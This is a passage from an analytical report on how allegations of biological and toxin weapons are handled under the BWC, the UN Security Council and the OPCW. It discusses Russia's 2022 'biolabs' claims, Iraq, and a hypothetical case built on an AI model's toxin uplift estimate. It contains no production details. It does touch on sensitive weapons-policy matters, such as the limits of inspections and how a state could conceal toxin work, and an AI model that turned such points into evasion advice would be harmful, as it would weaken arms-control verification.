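- a 2015 memo in which the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service worried about foreign control over the country's laboratories.

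Contracts and project papers are the right type of evidence for a programme claim because, if accurate, they can establish who paid for the work, where it took place and which organisms it involved. The United States did not deny that the 2005 agreement existed. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports the US reply that the agreement was meant to stop pathogens and expertise from spreading, and that Article X of the convention encourages such cooperation. The United States added that Russia had been a founding partner in the same threat reduction programmes and had benefited from similar work until it ended the arrangement in 2014.

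The two sides therefore agreed on some of the basic facts but disagreed about the purpose of the work, where Russia's case was weakest. The Russian paper argues that the agreement would create "legal prerequisites for violation" of the convention if Washington asked for strains because they were unusually virulent or resistant to antibiotics, but it gives no example of such a request. It also argues that the agreement's secrecy clause creates conditions for a breach. On both points, even the programme evidence supports only a claim about what the agreement would allow someone to do.

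Russia also took an American official's fear that Russian forces might seize the laboratories as a possible sign of secret research, but a government would have the same fear about any building that held dangerous pathogens during a war. The Kherson memo is an odd document for Russia to rely on, because it also warned that someone might use data from the American projects to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons.

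### Arguments from what the agents could do

Other Russian submissions argued from capability. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) compares the pathogens under study with the diseases affecting Ukrainians. Ukraine had 35,000 measles cases in ten months of 2018, outbreaks of polio, and serious problems with tuberculosis and HIV. The American-backed laboratories worked instead on agents such as anthrax and tularaemia, which cause few cases there. Russia concluded that the types of agent and their "accumulated volumes" cast doubt on any peaceful purpose.

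This follows the wording of Article I on types and quantities, but the paper does not give a volume for any agent, which leaves only the types. They are weak evidence because the American programme existed to deal with pathogens that someone could turn into weapons. The *CTR Ukraine Factsheet* from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, lists its priorities as helping Ukraine to secure its pathogens and to detect and report outbreaks. A programme of that kind would study anthrax whether it was genuine or a cover for weapons work, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is for an uplift estimate of a public model.

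Russia's own paper includes some possible peaceful explanations. Tularaemia has natural reservoirs throughout Ukraine, and Russia suggests that the low case numbers may reflect a collapse in disease surveillance. Russia considers the continued cultivation of cholera strains suspicious because laboratories can now freeze them instead, but its paper also lists 54 cholera cases in Mariupol in 2011.

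Russia made a similar argument about two projects on migratory birds, which it portrayed as an attempt to turn the birds into weapons. Birds carry influenza across borders, and the United States replied that the projects collected data on avian diseases for this reason, as part of an international effort that the World Health Organization encourages.

The nearest thing to an uplift estimate at the 2022 meeting was three American patents for technology related to the weaponisation of toxins, because a patent describes something a person could make. Russia asked whether granting them had violated the convention. The United States answered that a patent only gives its owner a legal means of excluding others and does not authorise the owner to produce the invention. It also pointed out that several states, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested "further discussions on best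 practices" for handling such applications.

This is a good answer to the charge that the United States had a weapons programme, but a less complete one about prevention. A government office had read and granted the applications, so it was fair to ask whether anyone had considered the risk. By offering to discuss best practices, the United States partly conceded this point without admitting a breach.

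### How the 2022 meeting ended

On 7 September, after Russia had presented its case and the United States and Ukraine had replied, 42 other states parties made national statements, some on behalf of groups such as the European Union. The final report, which the participants adopted by consensus, notes that the three governments had "sought to clarify their positions" and that the consultation had followed the 1991 rules. Its only sentence on the substance is "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting."

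Littlewood and Lentzos (2022), in *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, found that eight states gave Russia limited support, while more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. No state besides Russia formally accused either country of non-compliance. This count is the closest the procedure came to a verdict, and it shows that Russia persuaded few governments. It does not show which states had weighed the documents and which would have sided with Ukraine or Russia regardless of what the documents contained.

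Russia may have decided on its verdict in advance. In a later right of reply, the United States said it had learned on the first day that the Russian delegation was circulating a draft joint statement. According to the Americans, the draft concluded that they and Ukraine had failed to answer the questions before their presentation had even begun. This is one party's account of the other's conduct, but it fits with what Russia did next. Russia complained to the Security Council that it had not received the "necessary explanations" (UN News, 2022), and lost a vote there on an investigation.

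*The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* also notes that Russia kept raising new allegations, so the United States and Ukraine could never finish answering. Evidence about AI would make this tactic very easy, because developers release new models every few months, each with new numbers. State A could reply to every criticism of its trial with an estimate for a newer model. The participants could limit this by agreeing at the informal meeting which model version and trial they would consider, and by setting a closing date, as participants did for written observations in 1997.

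UNIDIR had hoped that the review conference in late 2022 would update the Article V rules. Instead, Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting in the conference's final document, and the conference produced no formal review of the treaty's operation. A state that requested a meeting today would still rely on the understandings of 1986 and 1991.

### The American slides of June 2026

The dispute revived on 12 June 2026, when an American official appeared to support Russia's side. Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. Her office's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) alleges that powerful people covered this up and that some of the laboratories did dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists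 alter an organism in ways that may make it more harmful. As the Kyiv Post pointed out, the announcement did not allege that the programmes involved developing biological weapons.

The evidence consisted of four slides. In ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), one slide refers to over 40 laboratories that the United States "built and supported" in Ukraine. Another lists the costs of four of them, from about $1.7 million to $3.5 million each, with the names of the contractors and the status of their permits. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for the Irish outlet The Journal, found nothing in the slides about 120 laboratories or gain-of-function research. Raymond also mistakenly writes that the slides don't mention American funding, though the cost slide has a column for US government investment.

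Little of this was new. NOTUS, an American news outlet, found that much of it apparently came from a page on the US embassy's website. The first slide itself describes the Pentagon's funding of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv as already public. The figure of over 40 laboratories is also close to the 46 laboratories and other facilities in DTRA's factsheet.

The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, was harsher, noting that one of the four slides was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins, that none came from a finished intelligence product, and that none substantiated Gabbard's allegations. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied the allegations and insisted that the country complied with the convention.

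According to the same newsletter, the last two slides came directly from a Russian briefing. If so, their publication by an American agency did not independently confirm Russia's claims.

DisinfoWatch, which tracks Russian disinformation, separates three claims that people conflate when they talk about "biolabs": that Ukraine has biological laboratories, that the United States supported biosafety work in them, and that someone there made biological weapons. The first two are true, and the slides support only those two. Nobody has produced credible public evidence for the third.

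Russia used them to support the third. A week after the release, Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, commander of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the convention. *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, a Russian state media report by Фещук, says he promised to seek clarification in international forums. On 20 October Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that someone had been developing components of biological weapons near Russia's borders, and perhaps still was. Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине* (2026) reports that he cited Gabbard's figures as support. These reports document Russia's position but are not evidence of what happened in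 the laboratories.

Vorontsov also claimed that the United States had explicitly labelled a laboratory in Odesa a "store of biological weapons", according to Sputnik Србија's *Русија* (2026). The closest wording in the slides is "Repository of BW and disease causing pathogens", where BW stands for biological weapons, in a list about Ukraine's laboratories in general. A different slide shows the Odesa laboratory with its cost and a permit from 2010.

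The phrase most naturally means that the laboratories kept pathogens, some of which could be used in weapons, as a great many public health laboratories do. Vorontsov's version omits the word "pathogens", which turns a statement about potential use into a claim that Ukraine had stored actual weapons, which would breach Article I.

Russia does not mention a new request for a consultative meeting in any of these statements, and it does not appear to have made one. RT's *МИД* (2026) reports that in October Vorontsov was still calling on the United States, as a depositary of the convention, to answer the questions Russia had already put to it. A speech to a UN committee is less risky for Russia than another formal meeting, where it would have to face replies and where it did badly last time.

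The episode shows how a government's published uplift research could be used against it. Gabbard's announcement cited an earlier intelligence warning that one laboratory in Ukraine "likely housed dangerous pathogens" and was vulnerable to Russian attack. The warning concerned a hazard, but it was used in a campaign about a treaty breach. Similarly, if State B's own safety institute tested the company's model and published a rise from 5 to 15 percent, State A could quote the figure as an admission. State B might then publish less, leaving everyone worse informed about the model.

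### The test case at a consultative meeting

Suppose State A requests a formal meeting and claims that State B has a toxin weapons programme, with the uplift estimate as its main evidence. The estimate is admissible. Russia submitted patents and vaccination rates to the 2022 meeting, so State A can surely submit a laboratory trial.

B would dispute its relevance. It could adapt the American answer about patents and argue that a public model's ability to help someone make a toxin does not show that B has made one.

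The estimate is not sufficient either. Even an excellent case, with purchase records and a defector, could not produce an agreed finding if B refused to join the consensus. A can at most win the support of other governments, each using its own standard of proof, and the estimate may make that harder. If A's delegation has half an hour to speak and spends twenty minutes on novices, other governments may suspect that it has no better evidence.

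The prevention claim fits the procedure better. Article V covers problems in applying any of the treaty's provisions, including the duty to prevent in Article IV, so A can ask why B let the company release the model. The estimate is again admissible, and this time relevant, because it bears on how large a risk B's regulators faced. Russia's Article IV paper is a weak precedent. In it, Russia accused the United States of failing to prevent weapons work that the US government was itself allegedly funding, so the accusation was in substance a programme claim.

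Other governments' experts could also review A's evidence much as they would a scientific paper, using the month for written observations to check the sample size, the baseline, the scoring and the version of the model. They could not repeat the trial, because a study like Active Site's takes far longer than the 60 days before a formal meeting. A could instead ask for modest specialised assistance, such as two or three independent statisticians with access to the raw data. Neither Cuba nor Russia tried anything like this, so the participants would have to invent the arrangements.

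A could not responsibly give every delegation the full details of a hazardous workflow, because even a closed meeting would offer little confidentiality with 89 states attending. If A removed the sensitive parts, B could object that nobody could check what the participants had actually done. The best compromise would probably be to show the full protocol to a few agreed experts, although B would have to trust them.

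The estimate is still not sufficient for the prevention claim because it does not identify a precaution that B neglected. B could also block an adverse conclusion here too. A is more likely to get a useful result if it asks for information instead of a verdict. It could ask whether B's regulators saw the company's own uplift tests before the release, and what baseline those tests used. It could also ask which safeguards the company added, and whether the company can still change them or has published the weights.

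B could answer all of these without admitting a breach, and could agree to a report that recorded its answers and proposed talks on testing models before release. The United States made a similar offer about patents in 2022. If B refuses to answer, A's one further step under the convention is to complain to the Security Council.

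## Complaints to the Security Council

State A can take its case to the UN Security Council in two ways. It can complain under Article VI of the BWC that State B has broken the treaty, or it can ask the Council to decide under Article 39 of the UN Charter that something, such as the release of the company's model, threatens international peace. An uplift estimate is much more useful for the second claim, because whether something is a threat depends on what may happen.

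### A breach of the treaty or a threat to the peace

Under Article VI, any party that "finds" that another "is acting in breach" of its obligations may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council opens an investigation, every party must cooperate, and the Council must report the results to all parties.

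Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, points out that under this wording, oddly, the complaining state must already have found a breach, not merely suspect one, while the Council only "may" investigate. The treaty's negotiators drafted a companion resolution in which the Council would have promised to act on complaints, without a veto and under a set procedure, but they dropped it. A state that complains therefore has no assurance that the Council will act. Complaining also takes the dispute away from the other BWC parties, and the treaty has no provision for returning it to them.

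Article 39 of the Charter is broader and does not require a treaty violation. Under it, the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. If it finds that one does, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. In September 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no state had caused it.

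The Council has fifteen members, and any decision needs nine votes in favour. Except on procedural matters, a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto a decision by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Seven abstentions defeat any draft, because only eight votes remain. The Charter also requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, but members have rarely observed this rule.

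Neither the Charter nor the BWC sets a standard of proof for the Council. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept", but added that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. In practice, the Council can act on evidence if nine members find it sufficient and no permanent member vetoes the decision.

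### Russia's complaint of October 2022

Russia made the only Article VI complaint so far, against Ukraine and the United States, on 24 October 2022, about six weeks after the consultative meeting in Geneva. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Russia's 310-page file contained the same information it had given the parties in Geneva.

Some of this evidence concerned objects and their possible uses. According to the United Nations account of the Council's meeting on 27 October, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, described containers from the Kherson region that could spray biological agents and an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes. Albania's ambassador asked how the mosquitoes would tell Russians from Ukrainians. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine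 and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

Russia attached a draft resolution to its complaint. The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to report, with recommendations, by 30 November (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*, 2022). Russia and the United States, which it had accused, would have sat on the commission, but Ukraine, also accused, would not, because it was not on the Council. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would gather information or what it would do with conflicting accounts.

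A visit to the laboratories would have been difficult in any case. Zanders notes that UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter, even where Russian troops were in control. Russia had also held some of the sites for months, so nobody could have shown that the samples and papers were as the Ukrainian staff had left them.

Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) says that members discussed the draft twice. Some asked Russia to specify the commission's mandate, structure and working methods, because the first Article VI investigation would set a precedent. Russia put the draft to a vote on 2 November without changing it.

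The UN Security Council's official record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), records two votes in favour (China and Russia), three against (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten abstentions (all the non-permanent members). According to Zanders, the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain. They included Gabon, whose representative had called for an independent inquiry six days earlier.

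### How much evidence an investigation needs

Lentzos concludes from the statements after the vote that thirteen states viewed the allegations as lacking evidence, but the number is probably lower. Nine of the thirteen states that withheld their support gave the weakness of Russia's case as a reason, counting Brazil, which said only that "the necessary conditions" for an investigation were missing. Of the other four, India wanted the parties to settle the matter through consultation, Kenya wanted an investigation that everyone could trust, the United Arab Emirates objected to the lack of agreement on how to use Article VI, and Gabon did not speak.

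Several members also described what they would want to see before an investigation:

| Member | Vote | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Abstained | "Credible evidence" |
| Norway | Abstained | "Probable cause" |
| Ghana | Abstained | A "compelling prima facie case" |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI |
| China | In favour | "Any evidence or indications" deserve full attention and an answer |

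These tests differ a good deal. Probable cause, a term from criminal law, means reasonable grounds for suspicion. A prima facie case is usually more demanding, since it requires enough evidence on every part of the claim to succeed if the other side doesn't answer. Almost any accusation would pass China's test. Article VI contains none of these phrases, and the members who used them did not define them. The tests all concern the decision to open an investigation, and nobody explained how certain the Council should be before it finds that a state has broken the treaty.

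Norway gave the most detail about how it had applied its test. Its representative said that the Russian file consisted mostly of "assertions, interpretations and conclusions" by Russia itself, and that the underlying documents pointed to peaceful cooperation. A could face the same objection, because its laboratory trial would be real research but the claim about what the trial implies for B would be A's own interpretation.

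Zanders also concludes that a state that has failed to persuade a consultative meeting must bring the Council substantial new evidence. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a post written two weeks after the vote, he wanted the BWC parties to make this a formal rule. The record only partly supports him. Norway and Ireland complained that they had already heard Russia's case in Geneva, and France said that Russia had admitted having nothing new, but no member said that old evidence could never support a complaint.

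A strict rule would also go too far. The accused state can block any conclusion at a consultative meeting, so even a well-supported complaint may fail there. It would be fairer to expect the complainant to answer the criticisms that other governments made at that meeting.

### Whether three permanent members cast a veto

Zanders thinks the Council was voting on a question of procedure, but this is disputed. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes" and did not mention a permanent member's negative vote, which presidents do mention after a veto. Diplomats from several non-permanent members agreed with Zanders, while lawyers for at least one permanent member thought the draft was substantive.

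A simpler explanation, from Security Council Report, is that a permanent member's vote against a draft is not a veto if the draft lacks nine votes in favour anyway. Russia's draft had two, so the president would have used the same words whether or not the question was procedural, and his announcement is not evidence either way.

If opening an investigation is procedural, A needs only nine votes, even if B is a permanent member or has one as an ally. Most of the history, however, supports applying the veto. In 1945 the great powers that sponsored the Charter declared that the veto should apply to an order to investigate because such an order could begin a chain of events ending in enforcement. But in 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, treating the decision as procedural.

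Zanders also questions whether the Council ever considered the complaint. Article VI calls for a request that the Council consider the complaint, but in its letter, Russia asked the Council to meet and consider the draft resolution. A state without a seat on the Council could not have combined a complaint with a draft resolution in this way. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that the complainant had written the resolution on its own complaint.

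Russia tried to settle some of these questions at the BWC review conference that opened later that month. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia proposed drawing up procedures for Article VI investigations. The idea was sensible, but other governments were reluctant to accept it from Russia because that might have made the allegations look legitimate. Filippa Lentzos and the Italian diplomat Tancredi Francese, who helped to run the conference, explain why it produced no formal review of the treaty. Russia wanted the final document to call for a solution to its allegations, but the United States and Ukraine would accept only a note that the meeting and the vote had taken place. A state that complained today would have only the text of Article VI and one failed attempt as guidance.

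### Resolution 1540 and risk in general

The Council has been more willing to act on a risk when it did not have to accuse anyone. On 28 April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors (people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority). Less than three months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology. Governments also worried that terrorists like those who attacked the United States in 2001 would seek worse weapons.

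In the resolution's preamble, the Council affirmed that the spread of these weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security, and expressed grave concern about "the risk that non-State actors" may acquire, develop, traffic in or use them. It then moved directly to binding duties for every state. States must not support non-state actors that seek such weapons, must adopt and enforce laws against them, and must keep domestic controls over related materials. The Council did not address how probable an attack was or cite a study that measured it.

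Several governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were imposing duties on all other states, when states normally take on duties by agreeing to a treaty. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned the Council's right to prescribe national laws but voted for the text. To address these concerns, the resolution states that it does not alter any state's rights and obligations under the BWC, the CWC or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

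Resolution 1540 is A's best precedent. It responded to the worry that people outside any state programme might become able to make these weapons, which is the same worry that uplift studies with novices address. The Council acted on it in 2004 without numbers, so it could surely consider an estimate of how much an AI model increases the risk.

However, it is not a precedent for acting against B. The duties applied equally to all states, so no government had to defend itself and the Council could accept a vague account of the risk. A state that is itself facing sanctions will demand a much more exact account. Permanent members are also more likely to agree on rules that bind every state than on penalties for one another's allies.

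### The evidence against Iraq

When Mexico explained its abstention in 2022, it cited the UN inspection body that the Council created for Iraq in 1999 as an example of a proper mandate based on established facts. Iraq is also the best-known case of a government presenting uncertain evidence to the Council as certain.

Iraq's legal position was unusual because the Council had already ordered it to disarm. In November 2002, the Council decided in resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach" of its duties and gave it a last chance to comply. Iraq therefore had to show that it had disarmed, whereas B would begin with no such burden.

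The month before, American intelligence agencies had completed a classified estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but gave only even odds that Iraq's programme included smallpox. The agencies wrote that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, but that it was probably at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500.

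On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the American case against Iraq to the Council. He said "These are not assertions" and described his claims as facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence. He called the figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent "our conservative estimate" and did not mention how little the agencies knew about the stockpile. He also said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents, mounted on trucks and railway cars, and cited four human sources for them.

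UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time. Nine days later their head, Hans Blix, told the Council they had found no such weapons, apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Large quantities remained unaccounted for, but he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", and added that nobody could exclude the possibility. On 7 March he reported that his teams had looked for the mobile factories and found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of prohibited work.

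Powell's presentation did not persuade the Council. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain abandoned a further resolution for lack of support, and the invasion began on 20 March without one.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, did not find the weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996. The US Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It also criticised the public version for dropping phrases such as "we judge", which had marked conclusions as opinions.

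In 2005, a presidential commission found that nearly all of the information about the mobile factories came from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence had interviewed him but did not let the Americans question him properly before the war. Another of Powell's four sources was a defector whom American military intelligence had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people who prepared the speech.

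Bayes' rule shows why the number of sources mattered so much. Suppose A had four independent witnesses to a programme in B, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Together they would multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625, and raise a starting probability of 5 percent to 97 percent. If only one of the four knew anything, the probability would be about 21 percent, and if that one was lying, it would still be 5 percent.

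The eyewitness account of mobile weapons factories in Iraq was false, but it was the right kind of evidence. A true account would have been strong evidence of a weapons programme. A's uplift estimate has roughly the opposite problem, because it may be entirely accurate but is not about B.

A might argue that AI allows B to run a programme too small to see. This is one of A's better arguments, but A should use it carefully, because the mobile factories served the same purpose in the case against Iraq. They explained why satellites and inspectors had found no fixed plant, so the failure to find one no longer counted for much in Iraq's favour. Without evidence that AI allows B to hide a programme this way, A would be using a guess to explain away the best evidence that B is innocent.

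Qualifications can also be dropped before an estimate reaches the Council, as happened with the estimate of the chemical stockpile. A trial's risk ratio of 3, with an interval from 1.1 to 8, could easily become "at least three times more dangerous" in an ambassador's speech. A could guard against this by circulating the full results before the meeting and letting the researchers answer questions.

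### Exposure to danger under Article VII

Another BWC provision, Article VII, might at first seem to suit a claim about risk. It requires parties to assist a state that asks for help if the Security Council decides that the state "has been exposed to danger as a result of violation of the Convention". No state has ever invoked Article VII, according to UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*.

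Under Article VII, exposure to danger is enough, even if no one has fallen ill. A could use an uplift estimate to argue that the model has increased the danger to its people. But the danger must result from a violation, so A would first have to establish that B broke the treaty, with the same evidence it would need under Article VI. Even if A succeeded, the other parties would only have to help it with antitoxins, doctors and equipment. B would have to help too, but Article VII would not require it to do anything about the model.

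### The test case before the Council

Suppose A has held its consultative meeting, B has refused to answer, and A now complains under Article VI that B has a toxin weapons programme. The uplift estimate is admissible because Article VI does not exclude any type of evidence, though Council members can call it worthless, as they did with much of Russia's file. But it is not relevant, because it has no bearing on whether B has made a toxin. It is also insufficient by every test that members proposed in 2022 except perhaps China's. If A brought the same trial again, its failure in Geneva would weaken its complaint further. A larger trial would technically be new evidence, but it would strengthen the part of the case that nobody needed to dispute.

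A could add that B has refused to answer its questions. China gave unanswered questions as a reason for supporting Russia's complaint, so the point might win A a vote or two. But a refusal is weak evidence of a programme, because innocent governments also refuse to answer accusers they distrust.

The prevention claim is stronger. Article VI covers any breach of "obligations deriving from the provisions" of the treaty, which includes the duty to prevent in Article IV. The estimate is admissible and relevant to this claim, as it is at a consultative meeting. The estimate alone would not amount to Ghana's prima facie case, because A would also need evidence about B's conduct. For example, a leaked warning from B's own safety institute would strengthen the case far more than adding another hundred participants to the trial.

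If A had such a warning, it could learn from how Russia made its request. It should ask the Council to consider the complaint itself, leave the drafting of any resolution to another member, and propose investigators who work for neither side. Their mandate could be limited to the questions about tests and safeguards that B had refused to answer at the consultative meeting.

State A would not have to allege a breach under Article 39 of the UN Charter. It could ask the Council to determine that the spread of models with this much uplift is a threat to the peace, and to require all states to have such models tested before release. The estimate is admissible and clearly relevant, because the question is now about the models' effect on people in general. It could also be legally sufficient, since the Council adopted resolution 1540 on less evidence.

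It is less clear whether this evidence should be sufficient, because the size of the threat depends on how many people attempt the workflow as well as on their success rate. The model would raise the expected number of untrained people who finish from 1 to 3 if 20 attempted it over ten years, and from 100 to 300 if 2,000 did. A's trial provides no evidence about how many people would attempt it, so members would have to rely on forecasts and police work to estimate that number. They might reasonably decide that the risk was serious enough to regulate without knowing it.

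A could instead ask the Council to order B to withdraw the model. B would reply that people could switch to a rival model with similar abilities, so removing one would achieve little. A would then need to estimate the uplift relative to the rival model, and that uplift might be close to zero. If the company had already published the weights, B could not recall the downloaded copies.

The votes may matter more than any of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon are American companies and Moonshot is Chinese, so a complaint about one of their models would be against a state with a veto. The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would give the complaining government little protection, because it does not apply to binding measures that follow a finding under Article 39, and in 2022 both Russia and the United States voted on Russia's complaint.

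## Challenge inspections and investigations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Toxins fall under both treaties, so State A can take the same dispute to the OPCW, where no state has a veto and whose inspectors can enter State B. At the Security Council, State A would need nine votes to start an investigation, whereas an OPCW inspection would go ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council voted against it within 12 hours.

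A would still have to tell the inspectors which site to visit. Most of A's difficulties in The Hague arise because an uplift estimate doesn't identify a site.

### Asking for an explanation

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states should whenever possible try to settle doubts by asking each other first. A state that receives such a question has 10 days to answer, and it must explain how its answer resolves the doubt. The questioner can also go through the Executive Council:

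1. The Council forwards the question to the accused state within 24 hours.
2. The accused state answers within 10 days, and the Council passes the answer on within another 24 hours.
3. If the answer seems inadequate, the questioner can ask for more. The Council may then have the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, appoint experts to examine the available information and report on the facts.
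4. If the questioner is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a solution, it can request one of the Conference, the meeting of all members.

A question under this procedure needs little evidence, only a situation that "may be considered ambiguous". On 4 June 2025 the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW (2025) used the procedure to ask whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the war between Sudan's army and a paramilitary force, which began in 2023, and whether Sudan possessed any. It also asked how Sudan's own inquiry could be impartial when the foreign ministry had already said it did not believe the allegations. Mauritania offered no evidence of its own and relied on other states' reports, including an American determination that chemical weapons had been used in 2024.

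Despite the short deadlines, the OPCW was still describing the clarification process as ongoing fifteen months later, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026). Sudan's delegation had told the Executive Council that nobody could handle the allegations objectively without seeing the information behind them. Its demand to see the evidence is fair, but a government hiding chlorine bombs would make the same demand. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sudan's government complained that Washington had ignored an offer to let American experts come and check. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States instead asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions.

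By September 2026 the public evidence had improved. The Washington Post had obtained videos, photographs, documents and messages that appeared to show people making and testing chlorine bombs for the Sudanese army. Two former OPCW officials told The National that the material looked consistent with a chemical weapons programme, although one of them, Lennie Phillips, thought it did not establish whether anyone had used the bombs.

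Philip Ingram, a former British military intelligence officer, added that such weapons are relatively easy to make. Like his remark, an uplift estimate would remove one reason to doubt the accusation, but it would apply equally to every country that chlorinates its water, so the videos remain the evidence against Sudan.

### What a request for an inspection must contain

A state can skip the questions and request a challenge inspection at once. The details are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which binds members as firmly as the articles do, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an American commentary on the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request must name

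- the state to inspect, and the point where the inspectors will enter it;
- the size and type of the site;
- the treaty provisions that the state may have broken;
- the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, with "all appropriate information" behind the concern;
- the observer whom the requesting state wants to send.

The requesting state must also give the site's location, if possible to the nearest second of latitude and longitude (within about 30 metres). It can attach any further information it thinks necessary, which could easily include an uplift estimate.

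The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the requesting state fix any gaps. The Executive Council can then stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. Because the rule counts all members, not just those voting, an abstention helps the requesting state. The inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members do not vote to stop it.

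Most of the scrutiny comes after the inspectors have reported, when the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. A state with a weak case would therefore probably get its inspection, but would have to defend the request later.

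### Five days' warning

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection by the standards of diplomacy:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site it is | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The inspectors reach the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of arriving |
| The inspectors get inside | Within 108 hours of arriving |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
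| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of their return |

With the minimum notice and the longest permitted delay, B would have 120 hours to prepare the site. Most of the delay would come from a dispute over the site's boundary, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows to last up to 72 hours. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and, within negotiated limits, search vehicles that leave, but they cannot search people or their private cars. These rules suit a factory that holds tonnes of nerve agent, but they work badly for a toxin laboratory because one person might be able to carry out its entire output in a coat pocket.

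Once the inspectors are inside, they negotiate with the accused state over how much they can see, under a system called managed access. B could remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It could also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals on the treaty's Schedules and their breakdown products. Only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on the Schedules. If the workflow in the test case yields any other toxin, the inspectors could sample it and still be unable to identify it.

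B would also have to allow as much access as it could, offer another way of settling the concern wherever it gave less than full access, and make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covered was unrelated to the suspected breach. It may protect its national security but may not use this as a pretext for hiding a breach. The inspectors also report how well B cooperated. A government that covered half the building would probably avoid a finding that it had made a toxin, but the other members would learn from the report that it had restricted access.

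### Why states have not used the procedure

No OPCW member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. In September 2026, The National still described one as a step states could take against Sudan.

One deterrent to requesting a challenge inspection is that inspectors may find nothing. Suppose A has the records of equipment purchases that raised the probability of a programme in B from 5 to 51 percent, and that inspectors would find incriminating evidence at 60 percent of guilty sites and, because of misleading residue, at 2 percent of innocent ones. If they find such evidence, the probability rises to about 97 percent. If they find none, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, and the probability falls to about 30 percent. A would still have good reason to be suspicious, but B could cite an official report against anyone who repeated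 the accusation.

A request can also reveal how the accuser got its information, since only a few people may know what happens in a particular building. B could respond by requesting an inspection of A's defence laboratories. In almost thirty years, no state has ever used the procedure, so the first request would look much more serious than the treaty's drafters probably intended. This gives every state another reason to let someone else go first.

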